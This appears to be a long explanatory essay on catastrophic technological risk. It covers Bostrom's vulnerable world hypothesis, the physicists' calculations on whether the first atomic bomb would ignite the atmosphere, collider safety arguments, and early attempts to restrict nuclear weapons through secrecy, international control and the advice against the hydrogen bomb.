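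A technology that improves smoothly can still cause a sudden change if its effects depend on crossing a threshold. Aeroplanes gained speed and range step by step after 1903, but ships remained the fastest way across the Atlantic until a plane could cover the distance without stopping. The first nonstop flight, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Bostrom imagines a harmful equivalent, in which greenhouse gases build up for a long time with little visible effect and temperatures then rise sharply. Thresholds can sometimes be predicted. Grace thinks that someone following the speed of rockets could have foreseen the sudden arrival of intercontinental missiles. Predicting a threshold in the climate or an ecosystem requires studying that system as well as the technology that acts on it.

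A technology can create a new kind of risk by changing who can cause harm, even if it is no more powerful than earlier weapons. Past accident rates reflect the motives and competence of those who had access, which for nuclear weapons meant a few governments with a great deal to lose. Beckstead and Ord expect engineered pathogens to be much harder to control because making them requires relatively modest knowledge and equipment. A single terrorist group might eventually be able to make one. This change in who has access supports Trager's priority of keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading.

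### Why markets and governments underinvest

Even a government that accepts all this may leave others to pay for prevention. Protection from a global catastrophe is a public good. Everyone benefits whether or not they contributed, so a country that pays for it gets only a small part of the value. The Future of Humanity Institute gives three more reasons to expect too little protection. First, governments have to agree on how serious a danger is before they can act together, which is hard when nobody has seen it happen, whereas in an ordinary market a few speculators who foresee a danger can move the price. Second, the costs of regulation fall on a few industries, which will lobby against it, while the people it protects may never notice that a disaster was prevented. Third, many of those people are not yet born, so they cannot vote.

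Nielsen (2026) adds in *Which Future?* that markets provide safety well when customers see the harm immediately. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years. Markets do badly when the harm takes decades to appear or falls on people outside the transaction, and both could easily be true of a catastrophe from a new technology.

The Future of Humanity Institute estimated that insuring against technological catastrophe would be worth at least $200 billion a year. If world output stays at $70 trillion a year and the future is discounted at 3 per cent, all future output is worth more than $2,000 trillion today. The institute assumed a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe over the century, or about 0.1 per cent a year, and that a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of that value. The expected loss each year is therefore 0.001 × 0.1 × $2,000 trillion, or $200 billion.

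The weak point is the 10 per cent figure, which comes from a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global risks, who were not a neutral sample. If their guess was ten times too high, the answer falls to $20 billion. The calculation also gives the value of removing the whole risk, which no programme could do. Still, the sum is not unreasonable, given that Nielsen reports that the United States alone was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety in 2014.

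### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom puts down to luck. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Such an event would be a global catastrophe, but not necessarily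 an existential one.

The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. Countries have no dependable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, so a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. If only one person in a million would do so, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide.

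| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's imagined example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone agrees to go ahead, but the technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | Whichever nuclear power strikes first escapes retaliation |
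| 2b | Very many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons | Global warming is several times as severe |

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He considers a general halt to invention unrealistic and ruinously expensive. Deterrence would not work on people who do not care whether they are caught. He concludes that stabilising the world against every type of vulnerability would require extremely effective preventive policing by states, and global governance strong enough to restrain those states.

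Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that continuously uploads video and sound for computers to check. It would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output in total. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, but warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are minor.

### Objections and replies

Most technologies improve gradually, so critics can fairly say that general policy should not be based on sudden breaks. Grace searched almost forty technological trends for jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress and found only ten clear cases. About a third of the trends contained one, but she had chosen many of the trends because they looked discontinuous, so the share among all technologies is probably lower. Even penicillin produced no break in the trend of American syphilis deaths. These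 findings are a reason not to assume a jump in power without specific grounds to expect one. They are less relevant to the other two kinds of break, because steady progress can still carry a technology over a threshold or make it cheap enough for a terrorist.

Predictions of catastrophe also have a poor record. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the dangers that people expected to end civilisation, though it concedes that each prediction needs judging on its own reasoning. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that one feared disaster not happening does not show that none will. The rule of three supports him, since twenty failed predictions are compatible with a success rate of up to 14 per cent. That rate would be intolerable if the twenty-first prediction concerned human extinction. The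 failures are still a good reason to distrust a warning that rests only on the forecaster's confidence. Reassurances have often proved wrong too. Nielsen notes that critics of asbestos, leaded petrol and the pesticide DDT made little headway at first because the benefits seemed so large.

Another difficulty is that almost anything can be called unprecedented if described in enough detail. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, complain that researchers on existential risk favour speculative dangers because nobody can yet rule them out, and they also suggest a plausibility threshold. If the threshold required a mechanism for breaking the past trend, a faster aeroplane would fail it. An engineered virus that escapes the natural limits on contagion and lethality would pass, because the mousepox experiment has shown that engineering can remove part of the protection those limits provide.

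Bostrom's remedies are the most vulnerable part of his case. Cremer and Kemp argue that an authoritarian state could take over the surveillance system he proposes, and that fear of extinction is an ideal excuse for emergency powers. They cite a study that found higher death tolls from natural disasters where governments had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. They add that the threat of nuclear war led the United States to give one person the power to launch its nuclear weapons. A world government with total surveillance could itself cause a global catastrophe, and no outside power would remain to stop it.

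This objection counts against the remedies more than the hypothesis, since a danger can be real even if the best-known remedy would do more harm. It also leaves room for narrower measures. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories need not own DNA synthesis machines. He also opposes research into cheaper ways of enriching uranium with lasers. Cremer and Kemp would go further and consider bans, which they think the field dismisses too quickly.

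Nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever invent. Nielsen therefore asks instead how vulnerable the world is at a given time. In his account, the great powers of 1900 could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity's survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, he thinks, bioengineering had plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups at much lower cost.

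These are Nielsen's own judgements, and he admits that people's intuitions on the subject depend heavily on their training. But governments can investigate his question in parts, asking who could cause a given disaster, how much it would cost them and what obstacles they would face. In the 1970s, for example, at least two people outside the weapons programmes worked out plausible designs for a home-made atomic bomb. They lacked the plutonium or enriched uranium, and the world's safety from such bombs still depends largely on how well a few governments guard these materials.

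## Calculating whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere

Experience with chemical explosives could not show whether an atomic bomb would ignite the air, so in 1942 a few physicists tried to calculate it. Edward Teller raised the question that summer in Berkeley, California, where a small group had met to discuss how a bomb might work. He was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic explosion would fuse nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and release more energy. Nitrogen nuclei can fuse too, and air is mostly nitrogen. If the bomb made the nearest nitrogen fuse, the heat might ignite the air around it, and so on until the whole atmosphere had burned.

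Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea seriously enough to take a train to Michigan to see his superior, Arthur Compton, at his holiday house. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), they concluded that they needed more experiments. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who had worked out how the sun produces energy by fusion, did a first calculation. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe remembered finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and quickly convincing Teller and Oppenheimer. At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski for a more thorough treatment.

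By July 1945, when the laboratory tested the first bomb in the New Mexico desert, Bethe considered the matter closed. He worried instead that a component he had helped design would fail in the test, which was called Trinity. Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the atmosphere would burn, as a joke to relieve the tension. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly thought the air had caught fire because the flash was so much longer and brighter than he expected. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists' confidence rested on theory.

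### Why the fire goes out

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret report of August 1946. They wrote its cautious last line a year after the test, although Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, takes it as a sign that the scientists hesitated beforehand. The wartime reasoning was probably similar, since a 1947 technical history of the laboratory describes much the same calculation.

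A fire spreads only if the burning part produces heat faster than it loses it. In air, the heat would come from pairs of nitrogen nuclei fusing. These nuclei repel each other because both carry a positive charge, so they fuse only when they collide at enormous speed, which requires extremely hot gas. The fusion reaction that the three physicists considered most important turns two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus. These fly apart, hit other nuclei and help keep the gas hot.

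Fast-moving nuclei pass energy to the electrons in the gas, which give off X-rays when they swerve past a nucleus. The burning air is so hot that it is transparent to these X-rays, so they escape without warming it. The atmosphere can burn only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

Since nobody knew the true rate of fusion, the physicists used a deliberately high estimate. They assumed that every close collision between nitrogen nuclei caused fusion and that each fusion released the largest plausible amount of energy. They divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of energy production and called the result the safety factor. Any value above 1 means that the reaction dies out. The wartime calculation gave a factor of 60 at about 35 billion degrees. In the 1946 report, the factor fell as the temperature rose, reaching about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees.

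No bomb could heat enough air to the temperature at which the margin was 1.6, a figure the three physicists called disquieting. The hot region would have to be more than 100 metres across to retain the reaction's energy, and heating it would take the complete fission of over a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, compared with about one kilogram in the Trinity test. In a fireball of that size, the electrons would also lose energy to the light passing through, which would lower the temperature further.

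The report still ended by acknowledging a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way. It called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. It added that even a fire that stopped after a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe.

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure these reactions. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen nuclei proved less likely to fuse than the 1946 report had assumed, and that bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would need about twenty times as much deuterium as it contains, and the bomb would need a yield equivalent to 20 million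 megatons of TNT, about 400,000 times that of the largest ever exploded.

### Compton's three in a million

According to a well-known story, Compton decided beforehand how much risk to accept. The novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with him in a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959. As Nautilus retells her account, Compton would let the project continue only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and the calculated chance was just under that. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.) About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million would have been equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths.

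Bethe insisted that Buck had misunderstood. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. Nautilus also doubts how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's quotations repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. The threshold therefore probably played no part in the decision. Bethe thought the confusion arose because Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations, or Konopinski's better ones. If Bethe was right, one of the project's most senior scientists worried for years about something his colleagues thought they had disproved.

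Bethe's testimony to a Senate committee after the war was also weaker than "impossible." According to Time, he said it seemed "extremely unlikely that there will be any possibility" of igniting the air or the sea. A physicist who calls an event impossible is relying on an argument, and that argument may be flawed. Nine years after Trinity, Los Alamos relied on a flawed argument about a different reaction.

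### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected it to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. Nielsen points out that the difference alone was about 600 times the Hiroshima explosion. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

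The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew lithium-6 would turn into tritium, which fuses easily, but believed lithium-7 would do nothing. Lithium-7 also produced tritium in the explosion, and much of the unexpected energy came from this.

Los Alamos physicists of similar ability got the nitrogen calculation right and the Castle Bravo calculation wrong. As Nielsen says, they were lucky that the error was not in the nitrogen calculation, but the two were also different kinds of calculation. For nitrogen, the physicists wanted an upper limit, so they exaggerated every uncertain quantity in the dangerous direction, and most mistakes would have left the answer safe. The designers of Castle Bravo wanted a best estimate. They also left out one reaction, and caution about the other numbers would not have made up for that.

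In the 1946 report, the physicists did not consider that neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon. By the 1960s, bomb tests had doubled the proportion of this carbon in the atmosphere. The omission did not affect their conclusion, because this reaction cannot set the air alight.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report can give only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument holds. The public needs to know P(*X*), which is

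P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader allows only one chance in a thousand that it contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The case where the argument is sound then adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

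| Estimate in the report | Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | about 2 in a billion |

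The second row is a real case. In its discussion of particle colliders, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small makes no difference to the answer, because nobody can be that sure that a long argument is correct.

An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century calculation that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on a faulty theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from within. At Castle Bravo, the theory was adequate, but the model of the bomb left out a reaction. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 through an arithmetic error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

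The assumed one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is flawed is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

The formula is undisputed, since it follows from the basic rules of probability. The weak point is P(*X* | not *A*). Most flaws in a safety argument are harmless, like the missing carbon reaction, so a flaw does not by itself make the feared event likely. The atmosphere could have burned only if the 1946 report had underestimated the danger by more than its safety margin. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that P(*X* | not *A*) is the hardest term to estimate, and they use one in a thousand only as an illustration. The correction therefore shows that a reader should not take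 "one in a billion" at face value, but it cannot supply the true figure.

They also argue that it does not forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two risks cancel out. They apply the correction to their own reasoning too. If there were a 90 per cent chance that this reasoning was wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the original.

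The last two rows of the table suggest that a developer can reduce this risk with a wide margin, which makes a mistake less likely to be fatal, and a second, independent argument, which makes it less likely that both arguments are wrong.

### Particle accelerators

Physicists faced the question again when they built machines that smash nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. The collider Johnson used to illustrate the trouble with tiny probabilities was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York state. Its critics feared it could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Others suggested that a collision might produce a black hole, or tip empty space into a lower energy state, destroying everything as the change spread outwards.

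The cosmic-ray argument is the usual reason given for thinking colliders are safe. Fast particles from space have been striking the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many with far more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions were dangerous, they would have destroyed the Moon by now.

This argument is incomplete, however, because anything a cosmic ray creates when it hits the Moon keeps moving fast and may pass straight through. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the products can be nearly at rest and have time to do harm. In 1999 Arnon Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would eventually be drawn into newly forming stars and blow them up, and astronomers see too few exploding stars for that to happen often. Dar's team concluded that the risk was below two in a billion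 for each year the collider ran.

Their calculation takes about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues note that if each step had only one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk the calculation was meant to limit.

In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because only people on surviving planets can observe anything. They corrected for this by using the Earth's age. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on ones that formed early, and the Earth formed fairly late. Their new limit on the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, which still supported the original conclusion. By then the Brookhaven collider, whose safety had been justified with the flawed argument, had been running for five years.

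The review for the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, was stronger because each later argument covered some of the cases in which the previous one would be wrong. Steven Giddings and Mangano argued in 2008 that any black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago and any danger would already be apparent. If both arguments failed, stable black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

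Ord and colleagues praised the layering of the safety case but did not think it was enough. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw in the whole case was one in 10,000, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no argument for a figure that low. The collider started that year anyway and has done no harm, though such a short record proves little about a risk this small.

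Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected to the way the Brookhaven limits were presented. A risk of two in a billion per year, though it sounds negligible, allows up to 120 expected deaths over ten years with six billion people at stake. He thought few people would call an experiment safe on those terms. He also found mistakes in how different versions of the safety papers stated their probabilities. The American judge Richard Posner proposed in *Catastrophe* (2004) that a federal board review such experiments and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival.

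### Who judges the risk

Both colliders went ahead on physicists' assurances that they were safe, and most of the people able to check the work belonged to the field whose researchers wanted the results. Johnson argues that American law makes this problem worse. A federal agency decides for itself whether its own experiment is safe enough, and people who disagree can rarely challenge it in court. The statute that lets citizens sue the government for injuries allows only compensation after the harm, and exempts decisions left to an agency's discretion. Congress wrote the statute on administrative procedure for agencies that make rules and settle disputes, and it barely covers those that run laboratories. Both statutes date from 1946, before government science had reached this scale. The Brookhaven collider was later upgraded without a new safety assessment.

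The people who run a project can misjudge its risks without being dishonest. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA's managers told investigators that they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 flights. The physicist Richard Feynman asked the engineers, who put the risk at about one in 100. Price (2023) uses the case in *Big Bang, Low Bar* to argue that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before anyone may ignore it.

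In the atomic bomb project, the roles overlapped almost completely. Teller raised the alarm, wanted to build the hydrogen bomb and helped to write the report that ruled out ignition. *A lost detail in D–T fusion history* (Paris and Chadwick, 2023) recounts that Konopinski, the report's first author, had suggested at the 1942 meetings that adding tritium would make a hydrogen bomb easier to ignite. Their work on the hydrogen bomb did give them one useful check, because they were trying hard to make deuterium burn and found it very difficult, even though deuterium nuclei repel each other far less strongly than nitrogen nuclei do.

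The Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman, an outsider, was not reassured. Before the Pacific tests of 1946, one of them under water, he wrote to Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He also worried that the public would turn against science if it learned that physicists had been careless. Bethe discussed the danger in print that year, but the detailed report stayed secret until the 1970s, so independent physicists could not check it. Even at Oak Ridge, security rules kept the experimenters from learning what their measurements were for.

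Secrecy also meant that the people at risk had no say. Compton later said he pressed on because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. Germany surrendered two months before the Trinity test. If ignition was impossible, the surrender made no difference to the risk, but for anyone willing to accept a chance of up to three in a million, it weakened the case for doing so. Nobody outside the project was responsible for reconsidering the decision.

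Johnson would let courts hear challenges to experiments like Brookhaven's without deferring to the agency. A judge who cannot check a 30-step calculation can still find out who did it, what they stood to lose and whether anyone repeated it. Neither a court nor Posner's board could have examined the Trinity test, because the bomb was secret. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team estimate the risk and a second team try to prove it wrong, which would work even for a secret project. The second team must have security clearance and no stake in the outcome. Unlike the experimenters at Oak Ridge, it must also be told clearly what the numbers are for.

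## Attempts to restrict nuclear weapons before they were built or spread

A few people could settle by calculation whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because that depended only on physics, but how many countries would end up with nuclear weapons depended on what rival scientists and governments chose to do. Some physicists foresaw this problem very early, and between 1939 and 1950 they and their allies tried to keep the science secret, then to put the whole nuclear industry under international ownership, and finally to stop the hydrogen bomb before anyone had built one.

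### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin for England, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. If a nucleus struck by one neutron released two, those could strike two more nuclei, and the number of neutrons would double at each step. He patented the idea in 1934, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret and urged colleagues to share related results only within a few trusted countries. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart quotes Szilard's 1935 complaint that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action".

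Szilard's colleagues had some reason to ignore him. Another historian, Alex Wellerstein, told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilard knew of no reaction that would release the extra neutrons, and that the ones he proposed would not have worked. A plausibility threshold that required a mechanism would have excluded his idea in 1934 but admitted it at the end of 1938, when chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei by neutrons.

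By then Szilard was in New York, where Enrico Fermi had just arrived at Columbia University. Fermi responded to the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!" He called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and when his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, he said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a speculative danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

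In March 1939 Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, both working at Columbia University, found that fission releases about two neutrons. The Columbia physicists finished their papers on the day German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. They sent them to the *Physical Review* and soon afterwards asked it to delay printing them. Szilard and his friends then proposed that physicists keep submitting such papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but circulate the results only among laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Fermi disliked the plan but accepted it because he thought the majority should decide. Niels Bohr, the senior Danish physicist, also agreed, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion. Two leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate too.

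Frédéric Joliot, in Paris, refused to keep his team's results secret. He believed in open science, and the proposal seemed to come from a couple of refugees with no authority to speak for American physics. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A press agency had also wrongly reported that Americans had announced his main result. He also doubted that papers passing between four countries would stay out of German hands. On 22 April his team published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, higher than the true figure of about 2.5. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

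Columbia had given up on keeping the results secret by then, partly because of a misunderstanding. Rabi learned that a physicist in Illinois knew the results and concluded that the secret was out, not realizing that Szilard had told the physicist in confidence.

Self-censorship worked better after war broke out. In 1940 Szilard held back his own calculations for a graphite reactor. Fermi lost his temper at the suggestion that he withhold his measurement of how few neutrons graphite absorbs, but he kept it secret when his head of department asked. Louis Turner at Princeton withheld a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element capable of fission. That element was plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. But in June two Berkeley physicists published an important result, the first step towards making plutonium, without seeing its connection to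 fission. Protests over their paper helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuade journal editors to send him their fission papers. Within weeks his committee was screening all American work on the subject, with no government involvement.

Scholars disagree about how much this slowed Germany. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's graphite figure might have changed the course of the war, because German physicists measured a much higher absorption, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the German experiment and concluded that the high measurement was mostly due to the graphite itself. By their figures, the German material absorbed almost twice as many neutrons as the best American graphite, chiefly because it contained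 more boron. American manufacturers had access to an exceptionally pure petroleum coke. Fermi's figure might have led the Germans to look for purer graphite, but they would still have needed a similarly pure raw material to make it.

Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. She concludes in *New report* (2015) that Szilard probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may have mattered little because that project was far behind for other reasons. Wellerstein sees the episode's main legacy as institutional. Breit's voluntary screening gradually turned into the Manhattan Project's military secrecy, which its founders expected to end soon after the war.

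Szilard wanted to keep Germany from building the atomic bomb first, but he never tried to stop the bomb altogether. Most of those who joined him did so because they also feared Germany. In August 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of such a weapon.

### An owner for every dangerous plant

Hiroshima showed the world that a bomb was possible, but many in Washington still believed in an atomic "secret" that would preserve the American monopoly. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

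In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe the months after the Second World War as a rare period in which influential people in the United States seriously considered giving up the country's nuclear monopoly. The war had discredited ordinary diplomacy, governments were already founding the United Nations, and many people expected the next war to wipe out whole cities. The atomic scientists also had great prestige and lobbied hard for international control.

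In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public electricity authority. Its technical consultants, led by Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspection alone would fail. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Inspectors would therefore have to work out what the owners intended, and the owners could change their minds later.

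The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own every uranium mine and refinery, and every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could run only the reactors that the report classed as safe, under licence. Inspectors would not need to judge a country's motives, because any enrichment plant in national hands would be a violation and a warning.

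A government might still seize the authority's plants on its own soil. To make this less tempting, the consultants wanted to spread the plants among many countries, so that no country could gain a commanding lead by seizing the ones it hosted. If the agreement collapsed, everyone would know and could respond.

The plan depended partly on a technical mistake. The consultants thought the authority could supply "denatured" fuel, which would work in reactors but not in bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is not possible, so some of the activities the plan left to national governments were more dangerous than its designers believed.

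### Baruch, Gromyko and the failure of the talks

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and rewrote it. On 14 June 1946 he told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet alternative.

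| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The international authority owns them | Private industry runs them under inspection | No international ownership |
| Plants that can make bomb material | The international authority owns them | The international authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at the end of a staged process | The United States gives them up at the end of a staged process | All countries destroy their bombs within three months |
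| Violations | No punishment specified | Swift punishment, which no country can veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own law, and the veto remains |

Each side wanted the other to take the first serious risk. Baruch's plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources and let the United States keep its bombs until the end. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, said that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Gromyko's plan put the first risk on the United States, which would have had to destroy its arsenal before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building one.

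Baruch put much of his effort into abolishing the Security Council veto, though the veto hardly mattered. Critics including Acheson pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war over it with or without the Council's permission.

The talks would probably have failed however well the proposals were drafted. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown American bomber crews where the Soviet mines and factories were. Stalin had committed to building a bomb after August 1945, and a physicist advising his delegation expected the United States to control any international authority in practice. In Washington, officials who believed Groves's estimate that the American monopoly might last for decades saw no urgent reason to give it up. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring turned public opinion against cooperation. By mid-1946, both governments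 were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or far less conflict over Europe, could have produced an agreement. They admit that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, but Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb.

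Some people were prepared to use force instead. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build nuclear weapons, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States at least to threaten war. Truman's government never seriously tried this. The public was tired of war, officials thought they had plenty of time, and the Soviet army would probably have invaded western Europe in response. A preventive attack would have restricted the technology early, but it would also have started the kind of war people feared.

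### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet nuclear test of 1949 prompted the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the country's nuclear weapons, to reconsider the "Super", or hydrogen bomb. A commission memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* describes a weapon that could obliterate 100 square miles or more. The commission asked its scientific advisory committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build one.

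At the end of October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. All eight members at the meeting agreed. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and had written beforehand that he could not bring himself to oppose the project. The eight also recommended making more bomb material and developing atomic weapons for the battlefield, so they were not opposed to nuclear weapons in general.

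They objected to the Super largely because its power had no natural limit. The size of a fission bomb has a practical ceiling, because its designers must keep the uranium or plutonium from starting a chain reaction too soon. The Super's fuel, deuterium, was cheap and does not explode by itself, so designers could keep adding more once a fission bomb could ignite it. A ship could carry a bomb of almost any size, including one too heavy for an aircraft.

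The committee considered weapons that would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs and damage 20 to 100 times the area. The range for area is lower because the area destroyed by blast grows roughly as the energy to the power of two-thirds (100^(2/3) is about 22, and 1,000^(2/3) is 100).

Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, thought the United States should promise unconditionally never to build the Super. They believed it "might become a weapon of genocide", and feared that the radioactivity from even a few such bombs could have global effects. They answered the argument that the Soviet Union might build one anyway by saying that an American Super would not deter it, and that if the Soviets ever used theirs, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be a comparably effective reprisal. They also thought the United States could set an example of limits on total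 war by holding back.

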